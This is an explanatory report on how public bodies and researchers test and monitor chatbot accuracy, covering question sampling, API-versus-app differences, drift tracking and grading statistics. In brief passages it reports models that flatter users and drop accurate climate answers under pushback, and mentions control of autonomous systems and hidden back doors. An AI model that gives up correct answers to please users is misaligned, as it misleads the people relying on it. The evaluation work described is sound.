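# Independent evaluation and monitoring of generative AI by publicly funded research bodies: methods, scope and limits

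## Who evaluates generative AI with public money, and what they are asked to do

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code in reply to a request. Most people encounter it as a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, or as the summary that a search engine places above its links. The companies behind these products test them and publish some of the results. Outside organisations test them too, and a fair number of these are public bodies, meaning here organisations that get most of their income from taxes, a licence fee or public research grants. They include government AI institutes, public broadcasters, data protection authorities, audit offices, university groups with research grants, and technical units that work for regulators.

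These bodies have quite different jobs. The government institutes have the closest contact with developers, and their remits centre on security: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that escape human control. Broadcasters, charities and academics now do most of the work of checking whether chatbots answer ordinary questions correctly, generally on their own initiative.

### The model and the product around it

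Suppose a woman in Leeds, born in mid-August 1960, asks a chatbot at what age she can claim her state pension. The UK is raising the pension age from 66 to 67 between 2026 and 2028, in monthly steps that depend on date of birth, so the right answer is 66 years and five months.

The model is the part of the product that composes the reply. It is a very large statistical program that learned patterns from a huge body of text and generates an answer a piece at a time. On its own, it has only what it learned in training, so if most of that text described the old rule, "66" is a likely answer. But she is using the deployed system, which combines the model with what the company has added: written instructions about how to behave, usually a search tool that fetches web pages, filters that block certain questions or replies, and an interface that may or may not show links. With search switched on,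 the system may find the government's pension table and give her the right pension age. It may also find an old newspaper article and get the age wrong, for a different reason than the model alone would.

A tester can reach a model through an API, an interface that lets other software send it questions. This is cheap and quick, but it often leaves out the search, filters and instructions that the company adds in its own product.

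The difference between testing a model through an API and testing the consumer app matters when results are published, because developers may dispute them on those grounds. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity whose income has come from donations, trusts and technology companies including Google and Meta, began using APIs to test ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models on claims circulating online. In five months it logged 39 major errors. For instance, most of the models it tested identified an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as a real photograph. OpenAI objected that API access was not the typical consumer experience of ChatGPT, and Google objected that the test had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel.

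Both objections are fair. The 39 API errors can't show how often the Gemini app misleads people, and they are a count of errors, not a share of answers. Full Fact replied, in effect, that outsiders cannot tell which version the apps are running. Google's own check is also weaker than it looks. The company put the same claims to the Gemini website after Full Fact had contacted it, and said the site consistently debunked them. But Full Fact questioned the models just before it published each fact check, and some models later corrected themselves by citing those articles, which were not available to anyone who asked before publication.

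An evaluation tests a system at one point in time against stated criteria. For the pension question, the criteria might be that the age is correct, that the reply mentions date of birth, and that any link leads to a page that supports the answer. Monitoring repeats the same evaluation on a schedule. This matters because a company can replace the model or rewrite its instructions without renaming the product, so a score from March may describe a system that is no longer in use by June.

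An audit covers the organisation as well as the product. An auditor would want to know whether the company tests pension answers at all, what it does with complaints, and whether its records support what it has told a regulator. The auditor needs access to documents and staff that an ordinary user cannot reach. Academics often use "audit" loosely for what is, by this definition, an evaluation from outside.

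### How many people use chatbots for information and news

The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford whose core funder is the Thomson Reuters Foundation, surveyed people in nine countries for its *Generative AI and News Report 2026*. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) gives the main results. In the six countries with earlier data, 51% of respondents now use standalone AI systems such as ChatGPT every week. Some 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. This includes researching a topic, asking for advice and getting answers to factual questions such as the pension query, which 18% had done. Many people also see AI answers without looking for them. That week, 57% had seen or used an AI-generated summary in a search engine.

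News is a much smaller use. Simon puts it at 9% in the same six countries, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. The institute's larger annual survey, with almost 100,000 respondents in 48 markets, found a similar level (Reuters Institute, 2026). *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and that only 1% of people call a chatbot their main source. In the youngest age group, 17% use one for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, noted that the same survey shows no increase in the UK or the US.

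Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reports a higher figure in *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026). According to Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, Ofcom interviewed 5,397 adults, of whom 21% had used AI for news in the past month, rising to 37% among those aged 25 to 34. Among all respondents, 13% had used ChatGPT for news.

The gap between 10% and 21% comes at least partly from the questions, since Ofcom asks about a month and the Reuters Institute about a week. Ofcom's *News Report 2026* (2026) also explains that its survey now invites people to count news they came across in passing, which raises the reported figures for every platform. Neither figure is wrong, but anyone estimating how many people a faulty news answer might reach should say which one they are using.

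Simon reports that 75% of people who had used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers, although only 21% gave greater reliability as a reason for using AI. Speed and ease were the most common reasons. In 27 markets where 9% of people use chatbots for news, the Reuters Institute found that 4% of all respondents always or often click through to the original source. Fewer than half of these chatbot users therefore say they click through regularly, and people tend to overstate such habits in surveys.

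### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is responsible for giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It is part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, and moved there in July 2026 when ministers broke up the science and technology department that had housed it. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* also moved AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption there. Taxpayers fund the institute with £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading systems before and after their release, with early access through agreements with developers including Anthropic and OpenAI.

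Its American counterpart was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until October 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence in general, so the new name does not mean that CAISSI tests only superhuman machines. CAISSI is a federally funded part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It cannot compel a company to submit a model. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists Google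 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the signatories.

Similar institutes exist in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia and France, and they meet in an international network that the British institute coordinates. Most are small by comparison. Canada has budgeted C$50 million over five years, Australia A$29.9 million over four, and the Japanese institute employs about 23 people. The European Union's member of the network, the AI Office, differs from the institutes because it also enforces a law, the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, it can demand documents from the providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

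### Regulators' technical units, broadcasters and the rest

Regulators need people who can examine how a system works, and some governments employ such people in separate units. The EU budget funds the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, which houses the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. The centre's staff help the Commission inspect very large platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, but the legal powers belong to the Commission. France's PEReN, a state-funded centre of expertise on digital regulation, lends data scientists to ministries and regulators. It has a limited right to collect platform data for experiments but takes no enforcement decisions.

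Public broadcasters became involved as publishers. The BBC, funded mainly by the licence fee, and the European Broadcasting Union, the association of public broadcasters, have had journalists grade chatbots' answers about the news. No statute gives them this task or any special access, so they question the chatbots as ordinary customers would. They are well placed to tell whether an answer has distorted a BBC report, because they have the report and can often consult the journalist who wrote it. They also have an interest in the result, since chatbots compete with them for audiences.

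Data protection authorities have a legal mandate on accuracy, but it covers only personal data, which Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep accurate. The authorities are state-funded and can order a company to hand over information. Their remit therefore includes a chatbot that invents a criminal record for a named man, but not one that gives the wrong pension age. The Dutch authority has gone further and tested chatbots as voting aids before the 2025 parliamentary election, but it also coordinates algorithm supervision in the Netherlands, a role that most of its counterparts lack.

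Media authorities such as Ofcom can demand information from the companies they regulate. Ofcom gets much of its income from fees those companies pay, so it fits the definition of a public body only loosely. Its News Report measures how many people use AI for news but does not assess the quality of the news they get from it.

Audit offices, such as Britain's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office, are publicly funded and report to the legislature on how government spends money. They have a legal right to see departments' papers. This right covers a chatbot that a department has bought or built, but not ChatGPT on a citizen's phone. University groups work on grants from research councils and similar bodies. They choose their own questions, have no more legal power than any other customer, and usually stop testing when the grant runs out.

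### The gap between the mandates

The institutes' own descriptions of their work show this imbalance. NIST's published task list for CAISSI covers "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. It also includes comparing American systems with those of adversaries and looking for hidden back doors in the adversaries' systems. It does not mention everyday accuracy. One of CAISSI's current projects is a guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a system adds to what a person could do without it. NIST is taking public comments on the project until February 2027.

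The British list is broader. Besides cyber misuse, safeguards and the control of autonomous systems, the AI Security Institute studies how AI could influence people's views and how society can become more resilient as it adopts the technology. This work can include accuracy. Research from the institute, published in *Science* in December 2025, found that models trained to be more politically persuasive also became less accurate. But that research was about persuasion and was far from a regular check on what the public is being told. In the July 2026 reorganisation, the UK government gave misinformation policy to a different department, the one for culture and media.

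International planning has a similar emphasis. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 100 contributors, including some from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU AI Office, to draw up a list of research priorities. The list opens with cyber misuse and with biological and chemical security. Its entry on consumer protection covers chatbots that flatter users' harmful beliefs and the protection of vulnerable people, but not whether ordinary answers are correct.

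There is a decent case for this division of labour, because if public money is short, it arguably should go to work that nobody else can do. Anyone with a browser can ask a model about pensions, but testing whether it would help someone make a pathogen takes specialists, secure facilities and, ideally, access before release, and few organisations outside government can get all of those.

Broadcasters and university groups can test generative AI, but they are not required to. A broadcaster tests news because news is its trade, a university group tests whatever its grant describes, and neither has to repeat the same questions the next quarter. None of the bodies described here has to test the question from the woman in Leeds, because it is not a security matter or news, it involves no false personal data, and the chatbot is not the government's own.

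Full Fact says that no independent, public-interest mechanism systematically evaluates whether these services are accurate. The charity has a stake in this claim because it is developing its own benchmark to do that work. However, the published remits of the British and American institutes are consistent with the claim, since neither includes checking everyday answers on a schedule.

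## Choosing the questions and collecting answers from a live product

Suppose a public body wants to measure how often chatbots give people in the UK wrong answers about pensions and benefits. It can't check every answer, so it asks each product a limited set of questions and treats the answers as a sample. The error rate it publishes will depend heavily on which questions it chose and how it collected the answers, and it has to settle both before grading starts.

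### What the questions should stand for

The testers first need to write down the wider body of questions that the set represents, precisely enough to sample from it. "Questions that adults living in the UK asked a chatbot in 2026 about their own entitlement to pensions and benefits" is usable because it fixes who is asking, where, when and about what, whereas "pension questions" is too loose. A precise definition also lets readers see what it leaves out, which here includes questions from people asking on behalf of an elderly parent, who may well be a large group.

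Testers also have to decide how much each kind of question should count. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot gets 2% of routine pension questions and 30% of complicated ones wrong, and 90% of real questions are routine. People would then get a wrong answer 4.8% of the time, but a question set with equal numbers of each kind would show an error rate of 16%. An even split is a sensible way to learn about complicated cases, as long as the testers weight the results by the real proportions before quoting an overall rate.

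Evaluators often can't match their questions to the mix of topics users raise, because they don't know the real proportions. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) took 18 questions from each of 11 categories in a standard test of social bias, and 29 from each of seven categories in a standard safety test. This ensures that no category is missing, but it gives a topic users hardly ever raise the same weight as one they raise every day.

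Ideally, outside testers would draw their questions from usage data, the record of what people really asked. The companies hold those records, so testers generally use substitutes.

Search engine logs record an enormous number of real queries, but they are a better guide to topics than to wording. Someone who types "pension age 1960" into a search box may write a chatbot a whole paragraph about her circumstances.

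Helpline records have the detail that search logs lack, but they are biased towards difficult cases, since people tend to ring a helpline after failing to find the answer elsewhere. Online medical forums are similar. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical consultation site, after excluding any that addressed the reader as a doctor, to bring the set closer to what people ask a chatbot. That deals with the phrasing, but people who write to a doctor may still have different worries from people who ask ChatGPT.

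Surveys can show roughly how many people use chatbots for health, money or news. But they rely on respondents' memory, and they only identify topics, so researchers still have to write the questions to put to the chatbots.

Official guidance is an easy source of test questions because it also provides the answers. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, used gov.uk pages to generate more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs for its CitizenQuery-UK set, then tested 11 models on it. A set built this way can't include questions that gov.uk doesn't answer, and those may be the ones that lead people to ask a chatbot.

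Experts can also write the questions themselves. They know which rules changed last spring and which differ in Scotland, so their questions are good at finding faults but likely to overstate how often ordinary users meet them. Questions drawn from fact checks are even more biased in this way, because fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* used questions drawn from fact checks. Broadcasters base their questions on current news stories.

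None of these sources is neutral, and a careful tester will probably mix them. Describing the questions alongside the published rate matters most, because "12% of expert-chosen questions about recently changed rules" is a very different claim from "12% of answers".

### How the wording changes the test

The woman in Leeds, whose pension age is 66 years and five months, could ask a neutral question: "I was born in August 1960. When can I claim my state pension?" She could also ask a leading one: "I get my pension at 66, don't I?" A tester could also write a hostile request, such as one for a leaflet announcing that the government has cut the pension age to 60.

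The neutral version measures whether the product gets the fact right when the user doesn't push it towards an answer. The leading version, which reflects how real people sometimes ask, also measures whether the product will contradict a user. The hostile version measures how well the product withstands someone trying to make it fail, which is useful to know but has little to do with the woman in Leeds. An average of the three scores would not describe any user's experience.

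Many test questions fall between neutral and leading. The Reuters Institute asked chatbots whether it was correct that Labour's energy plans would save families up to £300 a year. This wording gives the chatbot the disputed figure but also invites it to check that figure.

Users can also put pressure on a model after its first answer. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which 15 models abandoned accurate climate answers when the user pushed back. A test that ended after the first answer would have marked these models as correct.

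Longer conversations are harder to standardise because the second message depends on the first reply. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another language model play a troubled or conspiracy-minded user for 20 turns. They acknowledge that they did not calibrate this simulated user against real conversations.

Even an irrelevant remark added to a question can change a model's answer. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, asked each of their election questions in 22 ways, for instance with "I am a Republican" or "I am a Democrat" in front. When asked about the healthcare debate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both groups much the same content but changed the order and emphasis. Those models are long out of date, but it is still worth fixing the exact wording in advance and including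 a few paraphrases, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase.

### Setting up the product

The woman in Leeds probably uses a free account on her phone, in English, and has months of past conversations. A tester has to decide which of those conditions to copy.

The model being tested can depend on the account's subscription. When Pu and colleagues collected most of their answers in April 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant was the default for all ChatGPT account holders, and GPT-5.4 was available to paying users. A test on a paid account may therefore evaluate a model that most of the public never uses. The free version is the natural starting point for a public body, with the paid version as a separate test.

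Testers also need to decide how to handle search. If they want to test the deployed system, they should keep the company's default setting, because that is how most people will use it. Running the same questions with search on and off helps to show why answers go wrong, but some products don't offer the choice. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, could not switch off search in Gemini, so they added an instruction not to search, which changes the question slightly.

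Earlier messages affect later answers, so testers normally open a fresh conversation for every question. They also turn off memory, the feature that carries details from one conversation to the next. Wang and colleagues also used a clean browser profile, with no stored cookies, for each round. These steps make the results comparable but somewhat less realistic, because the product may treat the woman differently if she has already told it that she lives in Scotland and is self-employed. Testers could measure how much this matters by using a few test accounts with invented histories.

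Location and language matter for the same reason. Benefit rules differ between the nations of the UK, and the system may guess the user's location from her connection. Language can change which sources the product relies on. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots on stories from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. English Wikipedia was the most-cited source overall and among the top three in every region. Testers shouldn't assume that a good score in English carries over to Welsh or Polish.

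The company may also set some of the test conditions. Pu and colleagues selected ChatGPT Health, a health service within ChatGPT, for all 50 of their patient questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight concerned someone else's health.

Then there is the number of repeats. The same chatbot can answer the same question differently five minutes later, because chance plays a part in how a model composes text. Encarnación and colleagues asked everything three times under each condition. In the worst case, 21% of the questions did not get the same answer all three times. A single run would have recorded one of those answers and hidden the others. Wang and colleagues used five runs. (How many questions and repeats a given error rate needs is a matter for the next section.)

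Repeating questions through the consumer interface takes time. To avoid burdening the companies' systems, Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions in three hours. At that rate, putting their roughly 1,460 test items to one chatbot five times would take about six days without a break. Companies' terms of service may also restrict automated questioning.

### What to keep

A tester can regrade an answer later but can't collect it again. Pu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT in April 2026. When they returned in August to test ChatGPT Health, ChatGPT no longer offered GPT-5.4.

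The archive should hold the exact question, the full answer as the user saw it, every link, the date and time, the version label on the screen, the type of account, the location and the search setting. A screenshot takes little effort and provides a backup. Saving the cited web pages also helps, because they may change before anyone checks them.

Small omissions when collecting answers can distort results. ChatGPT's copy button left out a short opening passage that GPT-5.4 displayed above its answers, so Pu and colleagues had to select the whole text by hand. Encarnación and colleagues found that ChatGPT listed some sources in a side panel marked "More", so a tester who saved only the answer would lose them.

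### Do API answers match what users see?

Questioning a model through an API avoids most of this labour, and would be reasonable if it produced the same answers as the live product. In 2026, several groups tested whether it does.

Wang and colleagues at Stanford, funded by public grants and foundations, made the broadest comparison. They asked seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same questions through both routes, and submitted each question to every version and route within seconds so that no update could happen in between. The questions came from nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, bias and flattery.

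On average, answers through the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher than answers through the interface, with gaps of 1.9 to 4.6 points for individual systems. The API answers were also more consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the interface.

Testers can't correct for the 3.4-point gap by subtracting it from API scores, because the gap was far larger on some tests and the interface did better on others. The gap can also change which product comes out ahead. On the bias test, GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.3 through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%). Across the nine tests, the correlation between the API ranking and the interface ranking averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was only 0.11 on a general-knowledge test where all the systems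 scored between 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on a harder test where scores ranged from 12% to 63%. The API is therefore good enough for separating strong systems from weak ones, but not for ranking close competitors.

Wang and colleagues also tried to imitate the interface by giving the API the hidden instructions that the consumer products reportedly use. The answers became about as variable as the interface's, but the accuracy gap, measured without regard to which route did better, shrank only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The companies don't disclose exactly which model version each interface uses, so some of the gap may come from comparing different models. The tests also ran with search switched off or discouraged, whereas the woman in Leeds would probably have it on.

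Encarnación and colleagues did test search, using GPT-5.3 in logged-out ChatGPT and through the API. With search off, ChatGPT was again less accurate than the API. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to eight points, and on one of the two tests it made ChatGPT the more accurate. The questions were multiple-choice items about stereotypes and safety, where a web page often doesn't help. Search can find a recent change to the pension age, so these results are not evidence that it makes pension answers worse.

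Answers from ChatGPT and the API can also differ in the sources they cite. Pu and colleagues, who did not grade accuracy, compared the web pages that GPT-5.4 cited. They measured overlap by dividing the number of pages two answers shared by the number of distinct pages cited across both, so two answers that cite six pages each and share one score 1/11, or 9%. Repeated answers from the same route overlapped by only 17–18%, and answers from ChatGPT and the API overlapped by 10.9%. The medical content was much more stable, and differed only slightly more between routes than between repeats.

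They also found that several differences changed direction from one model to the next. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers were easier to read than the API's, but with GPT-5.4 they were harder to read. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar reversal. GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT, with nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and similar behaviour, while the newer GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. OpenAI's documentation had presented those API versions as the way to evaluate what ChatGPT runs. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which gave seven models psychological questionnaires, reports less hostile answers through the API.

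Researchers therefore can't trust a correction factor from one model to hold for the next. Public bodies that make claims about what people see should collect at least their headline results through the consumer interface. They can still use the API for broader coverage, provided they ask some of the questions through both routes in every round and publish the difference.

### Asking again next month

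If a repeated test gives a different score, the company may have altered the product, the facts may have changed, or the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

Companies often change their products without saying so. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and compared the results with those an existing benchmark had recorded in August for the same conversation openings. In August the model had shown about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, but by October the proportions had roughly reversed. The model's name was the same both times and ended in "latest", a label companies use for a version they keep updating. Dated versions are meant to stay fixed, but consumer apps don't generally offer them.

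A tester who monitors only the API may also miss a change in the app. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025 Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. Three months later the API score was still 75, but the web score had fallen to almost zero, arguably an improvement for users.

To detect such changes, the testers need a fixed core of questions, worded the same way every time. These questions gradually become outdated as new benefits appear and old disputes end, so testers usually add a second group of questions and refresh it each round. When they add or remove a core question, they should run the old and new sets side by side at least once. Otherwise, they won't know whether the score changed because of the chatbot or the questions.

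Graders also need to date the answers in their key, because correct answers can change. In 2024 a chatbot gave the Reuters Institute £7,500 as the amount above which British parties typically had to declare donations. That figure was correct until November 2023, when the threshold rose to £11,180. Graders who don't update their key will mark a chatbot wrong for giving the current figure.

Other researchers need the published questions to check the work, but a developer can also train a model on them, either deliberately or because they were in the text it collected. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, warns that this can inflate scores. It blocks automated visitors from its logs of models' answers, and for its hardest mathematics test it shows logs only for ten public questions. A chatbot with search can also find published answers during the test, even if it wasn't trained on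 them.

A public body can reduce the problem by publishing some questions and withholding others of the same kind. If scores rise only on the published questions, the improvement probably doesn't extend to what users ask.

### The 2024 election-season study

Cen and colleagues, at Stanford and MIT, ran one of the largest exercises in repeated questioning. From 23 July to 12 November 2024, they put more than 12,000 questions to 12 systems almost every day. The set consisted of 573 handwritten questions, each in 22 wordings, plus 32 unrelated questions from standard tests. The results are now dated, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the newest models tested, but few public studies show drift in such detail.

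The team collected answers through APIs. It would have preferred to use the same chatbots as voters, but message limits made asking 12,000 questions a day impractical, and at the time the team could not easily stop past chats from influencing new ones. It connected three of the 12 systems to Google Search to imitate a chatbot with internet access. The work cost $33,482, plus $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google, which had no say in the design or analysis.

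The study used two kinds of question to separate changes in the models from changes in the world. Some had answers that the campaign should not affect, such as how the election process works. Others, such as which candidate voters trusted on the economy, had answers that could shift with events. If an answer of the first kind changed, the model was the likely cause. Joe Biden withdrew two days before collection began, so the team added questions about Kamala Harris but kept those about Biden to keep the series comparable.

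To track so many free-text answers, the team converted each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far each day's answer lay from that model's average answer to the same question. The distance between two lists **u** and **v** is 1 − (**u**·**v**)/(‖**u**‖‖**v**‖), which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

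Several models' answers changed abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, and did not change back. The October change in GPT-4o matched an update by OpenAI, but the September changes had no known explanation. The 3 September change is odd because it appeared in both Claude and GPT models, and rival companies seldom update on the same day. At least two of the Claude models were also dated versions that should not have changed. The study's Perplexity model did change that day, so the team may have altered something in its own software, but the paper doesn't establish whether it did.

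The answers also fluctuated from day to day, although the team had set the models' randomness to zero and most of the models had no internet access. Any monitoring team needs to estimate that background variation before it announces a change.

A model's wording can also change without its accuracy changing. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict the vote by gender and added that Harris was not currently the nominee. Afterwards it typically declined in different words and added that it was not confirmed that she and Trump would be the nominees. The change was detectable in the embeddings, but a voter would hardly have noticed it. Both versions were out of date, because Harris had been the official nominee since early August.

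To save money, the team cut answers off after 128 tokens (pieces of words). The systems with search often restated the question and reached the limit before answering it. One apparent shift in October may simply reflect an increase in unfinished replies.

### Full Fact's ten weeks

Full Fact's benchmark is much smaller and closer to what a British public body might want to run, though Full Fact is a charity with some past funding from technology companies. The project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, appeared in October 2026. Full Fact's fact-checkers and data scientists had put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For the report, they graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand against benchmark answers published with the questions. The subjects ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support.

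They scored the answers on five criteria. Factuality means that the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly. Transparency means using good sources, being honest about uncertainty and clearly separating fact from opinion. Timeliness means that the information is current and that the chatbot recognises when it may not be. Consistency means giving materially the same answer from day to day and across different wordings of the question. Civic responsibility means treating democratically important questions with balance, not amplifying misinformation, and supporting informed participation.

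These criteria overlap. If a chatbot tells the woman in Leeds "66" because it has missed the change in the law, it fails on both factuality and timeliness, so adding the scores would count one mistake twice. A chatbot that gives the same wrong age every day for ten weeks is perfectly consistent, so the consistency score is most useful alongside the factuality score, where it can distinguish a stable error from an occasional one.

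The chatbots were accurate and reliable on many questions, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented old figures as current or missed a change in policy, and several gave a rule for one part of the UK as though it applied everywhere. They attributed claims to sources with varying clarity, and one model at one point stopped giving a coherent answer.

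The daily repeats are the best part of the design. A test on a single day would have recorded either the wrong Sunday answer or the right Monday one, when users could receive either. But ten weeks of daily runs, which would produce about 1,540 answers per chatbot, would still cover only 22 questions. Fact-checkers chose those questions, and presumably knew that devolved powers and recent rule changes were likely weak points. The findings show that these faults exist and recur, but not what share of all civic answers contain them.

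Full Fact promises to publish its results in full and plans further reports over the coming year. Its first 22 questions and their model answers are now on the open web, where any chatbot with search can find them, as some models found the charity's fact checks in its earlier trial. If chatbots score better on the same questions next spring, Full Fact will need some unpublished questions to tell whether the chatbots have become more accurate or have found the published answers.

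## Grading answers and calculating an error rate

Deciding which answers are wrong takes judgement, so two competent teams can grade the same answers and publish quite different error rates. The error rate calculation is easier to check than the grading, but mistakes in it can make a result look several times more precise than it is.

### What counts as an error

Suppose a chatbot tells the woman in Leeds that her state pension age is 66, that she usually needs at least ten years of National Insurance contributions to get any state pension, and that she has to claim it. Only the first is wrong. A team that grades whole answers records one faulty answer out of one, while a team that grades each claim records one error out of three.

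Readers can't convert a claim-level error rate into an answer-level rate without knowing how the false claims are distributed. If 100 answers contain eight claims each and 40 of the 800 claims are false, the claim-level rate is 5%. The share of answers with an error is 40% if each false claim is in a different answer, but only 10% if the false claims are grouped four to an answer.

Whole answers are the better basis for a headline error rate, because people act on the whole answer. The two correct claims don't help the woman in Leeds much if she stops work five months too early. The claim-level rate also falls when a chatbot pads its replies with true but useless sentences, and it doesn't count omissions. "The pension age is rising from 66 to 67" contains no false claim, but it doesn't answer her question. Single claims are easier to check against evidence, though, and checking them shows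 where the errors are. A team can get most of both benefits by checking the claims first and then grading the whole answer.

Graders need written rules for that verdict, which are usually called a rubric. NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, has a guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It defines a rubric as a grading framework, developed with experts in the subject, that has separate scoring levels and explicit criteria for each. For the pension question, graders would accept "66 years and five months" and probably also the matching date in January 2027. The rubric would also need a rule for "66 and a few months, check the government's calculator", which is true but vague.

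Testers can't anticipate every such reply, so they should try the rubric on a small batch of answers and revise it. NAAIMES allows this, but calls for evaluators to record each change and keep the material they use for adjustments separate from the material they report. Otherwise a team could unintentionally keep adjusting the rules until the result looked right.

A rubric can also include the severity of each error, ideally judged by what would happen to someone who acted on the answer. An out-of-date name for a government department is a minor error. Giving the woman's pension age as 66 is serious, because she could spend five months without income she was counting on. Telling her to cancel a benefit she depends on would be worse. Publishing the share of answers at each level, and which levels count towards the headline rate, is more informative than converting the levels to points and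 averaging them. In an average, many minor errors could look the same as one disastrous error.

Testers need a separate rule for grading refusals and "don't know" replies. Suppose one chatbot answers all of 100 questions and gets 12 wrong, while another declines 40 of them and gets 9 of the other 60 wrong. The second has a lower error rate per question asked (9% against 12%) but a higher one per question answered (15% against 12%). Testers should publish both figures along with the refusal rate. They also need to separate good non-answers from bad ones. If a woman asked about her pension but left out her date of birth, the best reply would be to ask for it, whereas a refusal to discuss pensions would be no use to her.

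Where possible, graders should work blind, without knowing which product wrote an answer. This matters most when they have a stake in the result, as broadcasters do. The organisers can remove logos and product names and shuffle the answers, but layout and tone often reveal the product, so blinding is rarely complete. When monitoring continues over a year, graders may also become stricter or more lenient, which would look like a change in the chatbots. The organisers can check for this by mixing some of last year's answers into the new batch and seeing whether they now get different marks.

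### How far two graders agree

Even with a good rubric, graders disagree. Suppose two people mark the same 100 answers without seeing each other's verdicts:

| | Grader B: wrong | Grader B: right |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A: wrong | 15 | 10 |
| Grader A: right | 5 | 70 |

They agree on 85 answers. But both of them mark most answers right, so they would agree fairly often even if their marks had nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, allows for this. Grader A marks 25% of the answers wrong and grader B marks 20% wrong. If the marks were unrelated, they would both say "wrong" for 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of answers and both say "right" for 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%, so chance agreement is 0.65. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

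κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Researchers often describe kappa in words using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.57 counts as "moderate". *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, advises against this, partly because the agreement a study needs depends on what it is measuring, and partly because the labels don't reflect statistical uncertainty. In the example above, which has only 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.37 to 0.77. (A method for calculating such intervals should capture the true value in about 95% of repeated tests.) That range includes values labelled "fair", "moderate" and "substantial".

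Kappa also depends on how common the faults are. If both graders had marked 2 answers wrong and 83 right, and split the other 15 as before, they would still agree on 85% of answers, but kappa would drop to 0.13. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists this among kappa's weaknesses and says that researchers can't reliably compare its values across studies. Gwet's alternative estimates chance agreement differently and, according to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model*, has become popular in recent years. It gives 0.77 for the first set of marks and 0.82 for the second. A public body that expects few errors would do well to publish the four counts in the table, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

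Disagreements between graders also affect the error rate. The rate here is 15% if an answer counts as faulty only when both graders say so, and 30% if one grader is enough. The team can settle the 15 disputed answers through discussion or with a third grader, and it should choose the method before seeing how the choice affects the rate.

### Using a language model as the grader

Two people who each grade 2,700 answers, at five minutes an answer, would need 450 hours in total. Many evaluators therefore use a machine grader, a language model that marks the chatbot's reply using the question, the rubric and usually a correct answer.

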